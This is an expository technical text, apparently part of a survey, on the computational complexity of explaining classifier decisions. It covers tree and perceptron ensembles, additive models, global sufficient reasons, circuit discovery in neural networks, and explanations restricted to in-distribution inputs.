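Suppose an ensemble accepts an input when at least half of its models do. It can represent any formula that joins several terms with "or", where each term is an "and" of literals. If there are m terms, we build one small tree per term, which tests the term's literals in turn and accepts only if all of them hold. We then add m − 1 models that accept everything. Acceptance requires m of the 2m − 1 votes, and the added models always supply m − 1, so the ensemble accepts exactly when at least one term is true. For example, the lender's rule, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃), becomes two small trees and one model that always accepts. A perceptron with weights of 1 and −1 could replace each tree.

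For an accepted input, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is valid. Deciding validity is coNP-complete even when every term has only three literals, so checking a sufficient reason is hard even for an ensemble of trees with three tests each. Making the base models smaller doesn't remove the hardness, because it comes from combining their votes.

With no limit on the number of trees or perceptrons, all four basic queries become as hard as they are for MLPs. Ordyniak and colleagues had already proved this for the check and smallest-change queries on majority votes among trees. The increase is largest for perceptrons, since we can find a smallest sufficient reason for a single one just by sorting its weights. Small weights make counting easy for a single perceptron but not for an ensemble, because the construction above needs only weights of 1 and −1. The queries are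 no harder for an ensemble of MLPs than for one, because a single network can compute the votes of several networks and count them.

### A few trees or a few perceptrons

We can merge two decision trees into one by replacing every leaf of the first with a copy of the second, dropping any test whose result is already known from the path, and labeling each new leaf with the result of the vote. Repeating this for k trees with m leaves each gives a tree with at most mᵏ leaves, which is polynomial for any fixed k. The single-tree algorithms for checking, finding smallest changes and counting then work on the merged tree. Finding a smallest sufficient reason remains NP-complete, as it is for one tree.

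The size of the merged tree depends much more on the number of trees than on their depth. Two trees with 5,000 leaves each merge into at most 25 million leaves, while a hundred trees with 100 leaves each, the same total, could merge into 10²⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who care about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. They also show that the number of trees, k, probably has to stay in the exponent of the input size, because the check is as hard as a version of the clique problem with k as its parameter. Bounding the number of leaves per tree by a constant removes k from that exponent, but the running time is still exponential in k. Even 100 trees with three leaves each could merge into 3¹⁰⁰ leaves, so the efficiency guarantee is useful only for ensembles much smaller than a typical random forest.

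Two perceptrons are enough to make the check hard, because they can encode the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of positive whole numbers adds up to exactly T. One perceptron accepts when the numbers selected by the input total less than T, and the other accepts when they total more than T. One vote out of two is enough for the ensemble to accept, so it rejects an input only if the selected numbers total exactly T.

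The subsets of 3, 5 and 6 have totals 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. If T is 7, no subset adds up to it, so the ensemble accepts every input and the empty set is a sufficient reason for each decision. If T is 8, selecting 3 and 5 leads to rejection. An algorithm that checks sufficient reasons for such pairs could therefore solve subset-sum, and so could one that finds the smallest change that flips a decision. Sorting worked for one perceptron because only the highest and lowest totals mattered, but with two the critical total can lie anywhere in between.

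This hardness result depends on large weights, as does the one for counting with a single perceptron. If the weights are small integers and the number of perceptrons is fixed, dynamic programming that tracks one running total per perceptron solves the checking, smallest-change and counting problems in polynomial time.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five perceptrons. They reduce from a two-stage version of subset-sum, in which we must decide whether k numbers can be chosen from a designated part of the list so that no selection from the remaining numbers brings the total to exactly T. The ensemble contains the pair of perceptrons above and a third that accepts when at least k designated features are 1. The input to explain has every feature at 1. A sufficient reason with at most k features must consist of k designated ones, because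 otherwise setting the features outside it to 0 would make the third perceptron reject. It must also keep the total from equalling T whatever values the other features take, so such a reason exists exactly when the two-stage problem has a solution.

The published proof adds a perceptron that always accepts and one that accepts only the all-ones input. Neither is necessary, since a majority vote of the other three gives the same decisions, so the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for three perceptrons. The proof also mishandles the case where all the numbers sum to exactly T. The answer to the two-stage question is then no, because selecting everything that remains reaches T, but the proof treats it as yes. Mapping this case to any fixed instance whose answer is no corrects the error.

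### Additive models

A perceptron adds up one contribution per feature. A generalized additive model (GAM) does the same but lets each contribution be an arbitrary function of its feature:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ).

For classification, the model accepts when the total is at least zero. The components fᵢ may be splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), small neural networks or boosted trees. Statisticians value GAMs because they can plot each component separately. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds that the computational difficulty of explaining a GAM depends on its components and on the values its features can take.

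Suppose a lender's score starts at −1. Income adds −2, 1 or 3 points (low, medium or high), the repayment record adds −2, 0 or 2, and debt adds −1 or 1. An applicant with the best value of each feature scores 5. The worst possible score is −6. Fixing her income at its current value raises this worst score by 5, fixing her record raises it by 4, and fixing her debt raises it by 2. We fix the features in that order until the worst score is no longer negative, so we stop after income and record, when it reaches 3. Sorting works as it did for perceptrons, provided we know the lowest value of every component.

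When each feature has only a few possible values, we can find these minima by trying every value, whatever the components are. If the components are splines, we can compute the minima by calculus even for continuous features. In both cases, checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest sufficient reason or smallest change take polynomial time.

When the components are neural networks with continuous inputs, the difficulty depends on their depth. A network with one input and one hidden layer computes a piecewise linear function with at most one kink per hidden unit, so its minimum is easy to find. A deep network can have far more kinks. The function relu(2x) − relu(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and applying it 60 times in a row gives a zigzag with 2⁶⁰ straight pieces. A deep component can therefore encode an assignment to many Boolean variables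 in the value of a single feature. For models with such components, the check is coNP-complete and the smallest-change problem is NP-complete, even though the model is additive.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still easier than for ordinary networks, where the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Here it is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for NP, because the algorithm can use the oracle to find the minima and then find the reason by sorting.

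Bassan and colleagues list boosted trees with continuous inputs as equally hard, but unless P = NP, this cannot be right for ordinary boosted trees, which compare a feature with a threshold. A component built from such trees changes value only at its thresholds, so we can find its minimum by evaluating it once in each interval between them. The hardness could hold only for trees with more complicated tests, such as reading a single binary digit of a number.

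Counting completions is #P-complete for all these classifiers, since perceptrons are a special case. If each feature has few possible values and the coefficients are small integers, the knapsack table can again be used to count them.

The Shapley value is the only explanation in the paper whose complexity differs between classification and regression, where the output is the total itself. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the expected output, over all orders in which features can be revealed. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature i in a regression GAM is βᵢ times the difference between fᵢ(xᵢ) and the average of fᵢ, so it is easy to compute whenever that average is. A classifier applies a threshold to the total, so the features' contributions can no longer be separated in this way, and computing the Shapley value becomes #P-complete.

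### An efficient algorithm for neural additive models

*Neural additive models* are GAMs whose components are neural networks. Users normally interpret them by plotting each component at sampled points, which can mislead. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a credit dataset in which one feature appears to guarantee a positive decision, but small changes in either of two others can reverse it. Sampling can also miss a narrow dip in a curve.

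Their algorithm uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output never crosses a given bound on a given region. Each unfixed feature may move by up to a chosen distance from its current value, so the guarantee is local. The algorithm first takes an interval that contains the minimum of each component and repeatedly halves it. At each step, the verifier checks whether the component can fall below the interval's midpoint, and the algorithm keeps the half that contains the minimum. It can process all components in parallel and stops when the intervals are narrow enough to rank the features by importance.

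The second stage relies on an exchange property. Replacing a feature in a sufficient reason with a more important one keeps the reason sufficient, so some smallest sufficient reason consists of the top few features in the ranking. Binary search finds how many of them are needed. For 1,000 features, this takes about 10 calls to the verifier. The deletion algorithm takes 1,000 calls and guarantees only an irreducible reason.

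Each call can still take exponential time in the worst case, as the hardness results for deep components imply. But the first-stage calls involve small networks with one input, which verifiers handle much better than large networks with many inputs. The number of halvings grows as two features get closer in importance, and exact ties need a separate rule. In experiments, Bassan and colleagues report smaller explanations than earlier algorithms found, in substantially less time.

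### Reasons that hold for the whole model

An auditor may want to know which features a model uses at all. A set S is a *global* sufficient reason if fixing its features, at any values, settles the decision:

f(x[S̄←z]) = f(x) for all x and z in {0,1}ⁿ.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that every model has exactly one irreducible global reason, whereas a single decision can have billions of irreducible reasons. To see why, call a feature relevant if flipping it alone changes the decision on at least one input. A global reason must contain every relevant feature. The relevant features are also enough, because if two inputs agree on them, we can turn one input into the other by flipping irrelevant features one at a time, without changing the decision. All three features in the lender's rule are relevant.

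Finding the smallest global reason therefore requires no search through subsets. For two of the classic model classes, this makes it easier than finding the smallest reason for one decision. For decision trees, the complexity drops from NP-complete to P. It is enough to compare every pair of leaves with opposite decisions, because S is a global reason exactly when the two paths in each pair require different values for some feature in S. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 4,950 pairs. For MLPs, the complexity drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete, and n calls to a verifier are enough to find the smallest global reason.

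For perceptrons, the complexity changes in the other direction, from P to coNP-complete. For example, a perceptron that accepts when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ + x₄ ≥ 8 depends on the fourth feature only if the other three terms can total exactly 7. They can't, so the fourth feature is irrelevant despite its positive weight. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is again a subset-sum problem.

Continuous inputs remove this obstacle. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ can take any value between 0 and 1, their weighted total can be 7.5, and x₄ then decides the outcome. Bassan and colleagues use this to show that detecting redundant features in a GAM with spline components is easy when inputs are continuous but coNP-complete when they are discrete. Their criterion is that a feature is redundant exactly when its component is always zero, but a feature is also redundant if its component is constant or if the whole classifier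 always gives the same decision. The highest and lowest values of the components are enough to test for both.

A global question can also be harder than its local version for MLPs. Checking whether flipping a given feature reverses the decision on one input takes one extra run of the network, but deciding whether it does so on every input is coNP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues state their results for trees as holding for all FBDDs, but the argument about pairs of leaves does not extend to diagrams in which many paths share a leaf. Suppose an FBDD first tests a feature s that neither diagram g nor diagram h tests, then continues with g if s is 1 and with h if s is 0. The features other than s form a global reason exactly when g and h compute the same function. Blum, Chandra and Wegman found a randomized polynomial-time test for this equivalence in 1980, but no deterministic one is known.

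The global completion count is the fraction of cases in which redrawing the unfixed features at random leaves the decision the same. Computing it is #P-hard for FBDDs with sharing, so the published polynomial-time entry is wrong unless counting is easy in general. In the diagram described above, this count gives how often g and h agree. Given any formula made of clauses, we replace each occurrence of a variable with its own copy. Let g accept when every clause is satisfied, and let h accept when all copies of each variable have the same value. Both are small FBDDs, and the inputs that both accept correspond exactly to the formula's satisfying assignments. We can easily count the inputs that g accepts and the inputs that h accepts, so knowing how often they agree gives the number that both accept.

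### Circuits inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks. Many of them look for *circuits*, small sets of neurons that account for some behaviour of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formalises a range of these searches as queries about MLPs.

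A *sufficient circuit* for an input x is a set of neurons that gives the same output on x as the whole network when we remove all the others. Deciding whether there is one with at most u neurons is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it once. If the circuit must match the network on every input, the check has to cover all inputs, and the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

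The problem stays hard in the parameterized sense even if the network's depth, numbers of inputs and outputs, and largest weight, as well as the circuit's size, are all parameters. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

The deletion algorithm also fails here, because removing neurons can restore a behaviour as well as destroy it. Suppose a network has two outputs, both at their thresholds, and two hidden units. The first unit raises output 1 and lowers output 2 by the same amount, and the second does the reverse. Removing either unit changes one of the outputs, but removing both changes nothing. A circuit from which no single neuron can be dropped may therefore still contain a smaller sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues leave open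 whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a sufficient circuit, of any size, that contains no smaller one, even for a single input.

They propose an easier target, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. One way to find such a circuit is to list the neurons in any order and test the network with the first j removed. The network behaves correctly when j = 0, and we may assume it doesn't when every neuron is removed. Somewhere in between, removing one more neuron makes it behave incorrectly, and binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may contain a great many superfluous neurons.

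The paper classifies several other queries for a single input:

- *Ablation* asks for at most u neurons whose removal changes the output, and *clamping* for at most u neurons whose activations change the output when set to a given value. Both are NP-complete.
- *Patching* asks for at most k neurons such that copying their activations from a run on input y makes the network give y's output on a set of other inputs. This is also NP-complete, although a quasi-minimal version is in P.
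- A *necessary circuit* shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Finding a small one is NP-hard.
- *Robustness* asks whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set H. This is coNP-complete but feasible if H is small, since we can try all its subsets.
- *Gnostic neurons* are active above a threshold on every input in one list and below it on every input in another. Finding them is in P, because we only have to run the network on both lists and record the activations.

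Adolfi and colleagues use these results to interpret how practical methods perform. An algorithm by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't be expected to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that some circuits match a network on test data but fail elsewhere partly because it is harder to find a circuit that works on all inputs than one that works on a single input. This explanation is weaker, because a circuit that nobody has tested on other inputs could fail on them even if finding a better one were easy.

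### Proved and open results

The table lists the results for the models and queries introduced here. Where a row lists several queries, the classes are in the same order. The last column shows what the results above leave open.

| Model class | Query | Proved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trees | Check; smallest change; count | P | – |
| Fixed number of trees | Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | – |
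| Any number of trees or perceptrons | Check; smallest change; smallest sufficient reason; count | coNP-, NP-, Σ₂ᵖ- and #P-complete | – |
| Two perceptrons | Check; smallest change; count | coNP-, NP- and #P-complete | – |
| Two perceptrons | Smallest sufficient reason | coNP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Exact class |
| Three or more perceptrons | Smallest sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | – |
| GAMs with few values per feature, splines or threshold trees | Check; smallest change; smallest sufficient reason | P | – |
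| GAMs with deep neural components, continuous inputs | Check; smallest change | coNP- and NP-complete | – |
| GAMs with deep neural components, continuous inputs | Smallest sufficient reason | coNP-hard, in Δ₂ᵖ | Exact class |
| All these GAM classifiers | Count | #P-complete | – |
| Decision trees | Smallest global reason; global count | P | – |
| FBDDs with sharing | Check a global reason | Randomized polynomial time | Whether it is in P |
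| FBDDs with sharing | Global count | #P-hard | – |
| Perceptrons, MLPs | Smallest global reason | coNP-complete | – |
| GAMs with splines, continuous inputs | Smallest global reason | P | – |
| MLPs | Small sufficient circuit: one input; every input | NP- and Σ₂ᵖ-complete | – |
| MLPs | Irreducible circuit of any size | – | One input and every input |
| MLPs | Quasi-minimal circuit | P for one input | Every input |
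| MLPs | Small set to ablate, clamp or patch | NP-complete for one input; NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ for every input | Exact class for every input |
| MLPs | Small necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Exact class |
| MLPs | Robustness to removals | coNP-complete for one input; coNP-hard for every input | Exact class for every input |
| MLPs | Gnostic neurons | P for given lists of inputs | Every input |

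## What it means to explain a decision over in-distribution inputs only

The definitions so far take every input into account, even those that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect on a simplified version of Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. A model made of if-then rules predicts a high income for one person in the dataset, a married man with a high-school education who works in sales. The only irreducible sufficient reason for this prediction has four features: his education, occupation, marital status and role in the household, which is "husband".

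If all completions count, the explanation must include marital status, because otherwise the completions include unmarried husbands, for whom the model's prediction can change. Every husband is married, so once we exclude such inputs, the other three features are enough.

Impossible inputs also make counterfactual explanations less useful. Marital status alone is a contrastive reason, because the prediction can change if the man becomes unmarried while remaining a husband, but he could not act on that information.

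### The out-of-distribution problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object more generally to explanations that rely on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. They study text classifiers, where researchers often test whether a few words explain a prediction by removing all the other words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. This fall is the *sufficiency* score, and a small one is good. The *comprehensiveness* score is the fall when the chosen words are removed instead, and a large one is good. Both tests must replace the removed words with something, such as a special mask symbol, so the resulting text may be unlike anything the model has seen.

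Hooker and colleagues had already objected that when features are replaced, one can't tell whether accuracy drops because information is missing or because the input is unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, because replacing the features is still what changed the prediction. They argue instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that initialised the network.

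Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only the mask symbol, so every explanation compares the model's prediction for a word with its prediction for the mask. If the training data never contained the mask, no data determined the prediction for it. They call such explanations *socially misaligned*, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

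Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts too. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. In one experiment with BERT, a language model, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from a dataset of sentence pairs. On these texts, the retrained models were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than the standard ones, and the choice of what replaced the missing words no longer made much difference.

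Retraining also changed the explanation scores. When Hase and colleagues sampled explanations at random and kept the best, the sufficiency score on the sentence pairs was −1.54 for standard models and 15.38 for retrained ones. On a dataset of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62 with retraining. Standard models therefore looked easier to explain. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the inputs being out of distribution for those models, which makes it easier to find words that push the confidence to 0 or 1.

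The evidence for that is indirect. The scores compare two differently trained models, and lower confidence on a fragment may be justified for a model that was trained on fragments. Sufficiency also changed little on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that retraining removes the influence of the random seed.

### The context and the detector

Retraining changes the model so that out-of-distribution inputs become in-distribution. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and exclude those inputs from the explanation. Amir and colleagues formalise this with a *context* C, the set of inputs that count as in-distribution, and a *detector* π, a model with π(x) = 1 if x is in C and π(x) = 0 otherwise. All inputs in C count equally, however rare they are, whereas the probability distributions used later for Shapley values weight inputs by how likely they are.

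Each of the three queries gets one extra condition. A set S is a sufficient reason over the context if

f(x[S̄←z]) = f(x) for every z in {0,1}ⁿ with π(x[S̄←z]) = 1.

It is a contrastive reason over the context if

f(x[S←z]) ≠ f(x) and π(x[S←z]) = 1 for some z in {0,1}ⁿ.

The completion count becomes

c(S) = the number of inputs x′ that agree with x on S and have π(x′) = 1 and f(x′) = 1.

If the detector accepts every input, these are the ordinary definitions. Otherwise, it can matter whether one counts approvals or refusals, because the two counts add up to the number of completions in the context, which may itself be hard to compute. For example, if the detector is a perceptron with large weights, counting the inputs it accepts is #P-complete.

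### The lender's rule when two features always agree

The lender still uses f(x) = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), and the approved applicant has a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor, x = (1, 1, 1). Now suppose that people have a clean record exactly when they have a steady income. This context, x₁ = x₂, leaves four possible applicants: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The lender refuses the first two and approves the other two.

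| Features fixed at 1 | Completions in the context | Approved | Sufficient over the context? | Sufficient over all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | no | no |
| {1} | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| {3} | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The smallest sufficient reason shrinks from two features to one, either {1} or {2}. The smallest contrastive reason grows from one feature to two, {1, 2}. Over all inputs, losing her income was enough for a refusal, but (0, 1, 1) is no longer a possible applicant, so she would have to lose both her income and her clean record.

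In this context, the lender's rule makes the same decisions as the rules "approve if x₁" and "approve if x₂". All three fit training data from the context equally well, so which one a learning algorithm returns depends on how it breaks ties. Over all inputs, the smallest sufficient reason for (1, 1, 1) is {1} under "approve if x₁", {2} under "approve if x₂", and either {1, 2} or {1, 3} under the lender's rule. Over the context, the smallest sufficient reasons are {1} and {2} under all three rules. This is a Boolean version of the point about random initialisation, and perhaps the best argument for in-distribution explanations.

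### Which properties survive

Every ordinary sufficient reason is still sufficient over a context. If all completions of S get the decision f(x), then so do the completions in the context. By the same argument, a reason that is sufficient over one context is also sufficient over any subset of it.

For contrastive reasons, the implication is reversed. Every contrastive reason over the context is also an ordinary contrastive reason, because any input in the context that reverses the decision is also in the full space. Restricting the inputs therefore cannot make the smallest sufficient reason larger or the smallest contrastive reason smaller.

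Two facts about ordinary reasons still hold. Adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features can only rule out completions. S is sufficient exactly when its complement S̄ is not contrastive, because both conditions mean that no completion of S in the context reverses the decision.

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so the deletion algorithm still works. For the approved applicant, it drops feature 1 because {2, 3} is now sufficient, keeps feature 2 because {3} is not, and drops feature 3 because {2} is sufficient. Each check may be harder because it now involves the detector as well as the model.

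A model that isn't constant may still give the same decision on every input in the context. In that case, no change that stays within the context reverses the decision, so there is no smallest change, and the empty set is a sufficient reason.

### Features that the model never reads

When x₁ = x₂ throughout the context, {1} and {2} convey the same information, but the choice of which to report can hide the feature the model uses. Suppose the lender's model is "approve if x₁". Then {2} is still a sufficient reason over the context, although the model does not use x₂. If x₁ recorded the applicant's sex and x₂ were an innocuous fact that always went with it, the lender could truthfully report that the innocuous fact was enough to determine the decision.

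No definition that depends only on the model's decisions inside the context can prevent this, because "approve if x₁" and "approve if x₂" are the same function there. An auditor who wants to know which features a model uses has to test it on inputs that break the correlation, even if no real applicant has those values. So whether to exclude impossible inputs depends on what the explanation is for.

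### Explaining an input outside the context

The definitions of Amir and colleagues do not require the explained input x to be in the context, and they can give absurd answers when it isn't. Suppose the lender stops accepting guarantors, so the context is x₃ = 0, and someone asks about an old approval, x = (1, 1, 1). No input in the context has x₃ = 1, so {3} has no completions there and is vacuously a sufficient reason for the approval. It is also a sufficient reason for the old refusal of (0, 1, 1), so under these definitions having a guarantor guarantees both approval and refusal.

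If x is in the context, this can't happen, because every set S has at least one completion in the context, namely x. Reasons for opposite decisions then also exclude each other, because an input in the context that matched both would have to get both decisions. The work on logical constraints discussed below requires x to be in the context, which seems sensible.

### A detector that makes mistakes

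Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect detector is hard to obtain, and say that π can be viewed as an approximation of the intended context. Its errors affect different queries in different ways. Suppose the true context is x₁ = x₂ and the detector wrongly accepts (0, 1, 1). The lender refuses that applicant, so {2} is no longer sufficient, and {1} becomes contrastive again. The approved applicant would hear that losing her income alone would get her refused, although in this context she can't lose her income without also losing her clean record.

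Suppose instead the detector wrongly rejects (0, 0, 1). The only remaining applicant with a guarantor is (1, 1, 1), so {3} becomes a sufficient reason, which implies that having a guarantor is enough for approval. This is false, since a real applicant with a guarantor but neither a steady income nor a clean record would be refused.

In general, a detector that accepts too many inputs gives sufficient reasons that are true but may be longer than necessary, and its counterfactuals may be impossible. If it rejects too many, the sufficient reasons may be false, and the counterfactuals are all possible but may not include the smallest one. A developer who can't avoid errors would therefore want an over-inclusive detector for sufficient reasons and an over-strict one for counterfactuals.

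Yu and colleagues obtain their restrictions from data. For each feature, their method uses a logic solver to list short if-then rules that predict it and have no exceptions in the dataset, such as "if husband, then married". A rule may still have exceptions in the world, in which case it excludes real people. For example, everyone with a master's degree in the six-person sample that illustrates the method is a wife, so "if master's degree, then wife" would qualify as a rule. Such accidents are rarer in larger datasets. Yu and colleagues assume the data are trustworthy, but their method also reports which rules each explanation used, so a person can reject a bad one.

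### Constraints as "don't care" values

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, start from known logical constraints, such as course prerequisites. They treat a classifier under constraints as a *partial* function, which is 0 or 1 on inputs that satisfy the constraints and undefined on the rest. Circuit designers have long used such functions because, for inputs that never occur, they can choose whichever output makes the circuit simplest. Gorji and Rubin require that reasons not depend on how the classifier behaves on inputs that violate the constraints, and, like Darwiche and Hirth, they count only irreducible reasons.

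Their main technical result reduces the problem to finding ordinary sufficient reasons for a modified classifier. To explain an approval, we change the classifier so that it also approves every impossible input. If κ is a formula for the constraints and φ a formula for the classifier, the new classifier is κ → φ ("if κ, then φ"). For the lender in the context x₁ = x₂, the new classifier rejects only (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so it is the rule x₁ ∨ x₂. The irreducible reasons for (1, 1, 1) are then {1} and {2}, as in the table.

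Rejecting impossible inputs gives κ ∧ φ. For the lender this is x₁ ∧ x₂, and the only irreducible reason is {1, 2}. Gorji and Rubin point out that this choice gives the least concise reasons for an approval, because a reason must then guarantee that the input is possible as well as approved. To explain a refusal, though, the impossible inputs should be rejected.

Their example is a company that shortlists graduates according to whether they took Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence (AI). The classifier shortlists a student who took Probability and AI but neither of the other two. Over all inputs, the only irreducible reason is that she took Probability and AI and did not take Logic. But the school makes Probability a prerequisite for AI, so taking AI implies having taken Probability. With the constraints, the reason is that she took AI and did not take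 Logic.

For a student who took only Logic and Knowledge Representation, the reason shrinks from both courses to Knowledge Representation alone. This depends on the further constraint that anyone who takes Knowledge Representation must also have taken AI or Logic.

Gorji and Rubin also trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether they would recover well. The dataset records a patient's age band as seven yes/no features, exactly one of which is true. For one patient in the first band, the ordinary sufficient reason had four parts, including "not in the sixth band" and "not in the seventh band". Under the constraint that exactly one age feature is true, one sufficient reason had three parts, because "in the first band" replaced those two.

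Constraints can shorten some reasons while increasing the total number. In a decision tree for judging tic-tac-toe boards, one decision had 8 reasons without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both symbols, and 46 when the players also had to alternate.

### Redundant reasons and coverage

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that many of these extra reasons are worthless. In one of their examples, the classifier outputs the last of n features, and the constraints make that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other features are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, any 10 of the first 20 form an irreducible reason over the context, which gives 184,756 reasons in addition to the obvious one, feature 21 alone.

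They propose to filter reasons by *coverage*, the set of inputs in the context that match x on the features of the reason. A sufficient reason is coverage-based if no other sufficient reason covers all the same inputs and more. In the first example of a restricted context, guarantors only sign for people with a clean record, and the lender's approval of (1, 1, 1) has two irreducible reasons, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The first covers (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the second covers only (1, 1, 1), so the filter discards {1, 3}. In the example with 21 features, {21} is the only irreducible reason the filter keeps.

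When two irreducible reasons have the same coverage, as {1} and {2} do in the context x₁ = x₂, both remain. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a *preferred* version that keeps one arbitrarily chosen reason from each group with the same coverage.

They filter by coverage partly to remove reasons that merely correlate with the decision, but the filter doesn't always do that. Suppose the lender's data include a fourth feature, which is 1 exactly when a rival lender with the same rule has approved the applicant. The model ignores this feature. For an applicant with all four features at 1, the irreducible reasons over the context are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4}. Reason {4} covers every approved applicant and each of the others covers only some, so the filter keeps {4} and discards the two reasons made up of features the model uses.

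Coverage also makes explanations harder to compute. To test whether a sufficient reason E is coverage-based, we have to check, for every other set of features, that either some input in the context shows it isn't sufficient or it doesn't cover more than E. This condition has the form "for all … there is …", which puts the problem in Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ with the quantifiers in the opposite order. Cooper and Amgoud prove that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete by reducing from the problem of deciding whether, for every w, some z makes a formula φ(w, z) true.

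Slightly simplified, the reduction uses two features aᵢ and bᵢ for each variable wᵢ, one feature for each variable in z, and a switch e. The context allows two kinds of input. If e is 1, every aᵢ and bᵢ is 1. If e is 0, exactly one of each pair is 1, and aᵢ = 1 means that wᵢ is true. The classifier accepts when e is 1 or φ is false. Every feature of the input to explain is 1, so {e} is a sufficient reason.

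A rival that covers more than {e} can contain only features aᵢ and bᵢ, because the z features are free when e is 1. It can't contain both aᵢ and bᵢ for the same i, since both are 1 only when e is 1. So the rival assigns values to some or all of the variables in w, and if it is sufficient, it stays sufficient when we fill in the missing values. Once all of w is specified, the rival is sufficient exactly when no z makes φ true. Therefore {e} is coverage-based exactly when every w has a z that makes φ true.

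In this proof, the formula φ is part of the classifier, so the proof applies to neural networks, which can represent any formula. It does not show that the problem is equally hard for decision trees.

To find a coverage-based reason, Cooper and Amgoud start with all n features and repeatedly replace the current reason with one of strictly larger coverage until none exists. Each replacement shortens the list of x's feature values that the reason implies within the context, so n calls to an oracle for the Π₂ᵖ test are enough. Another 2n calls to a SAT solver make the result irreducible. Finding a preferred reason takes no more calls, since any irreducible coverage-based reason can serve as one. Without the coverage filter, n checks in coNP are enough, provided that the model and the detector run in polynomial time. Cooper and Amgoud also define versions that need less computation because they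 consider only a sample of inputs, but the guarantees may fail outside the sample.

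## How an out-of-distribution detector can make explanations harder

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a steady income (x₁ = 1) and ignores everything else. Over all inputs, the smallest change that reverses an approval is clearly the loss of that income. Over a context, the detector may reject the input that results, and other features then have to change too until the detector accepts. If the detector is a neural network, finding the smallest change can be as hard as SAT.

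Given any logical formula φ over the other features, we can build an MLP detector that accepts every input with x₁ = 1, and accepts an input with x₁ = 0 exactly when its other features satisfy φ. The context then contains every approved applicant, and it contains a refused applicant exactly when φ is satisfiable. An algorithm that could tell whether any in-distribution change reverses an approval would therefore solve SAT, even though the classifier is a decision tree with a single test. Counting the refused applicants in the context is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy φ.

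### Two lower bounds

Amir and colleagues prove that a detector can cause this difficulty for many kinds of explanation. Under mild conditions, explaining a classifier over a context is at least as hard as explaining the classifier over all inputs, and at least as hard as explaining the detector, treated as a classifier, over all inputs.

Amir and colleagues cover many forms of explanation at once by defining an abstract query, a logical formula that refers to the model only through the statement "giving the features in S their values from z reverses the decision", or f(x[S←z]) ≠ f(x). The formula can put "there is" or "for all" before S and z, and can limit the size of S. (It is a formula of second-order logic because it quantifies over sets of features.) For the smallest change, the formula is true if some S with at most k features and some z make the statement true. For the smallest sufficient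 reason, it is true if, for some S with at most k features, no z makes the statement true for S̄. A counting query returns the number of choices that make the formula true. To restrict any of these queries to a context, they add "and π(x[S←z]) = 1" to the statement. If two problems make the statement true for the same S and z, they have the same answer to every such query.

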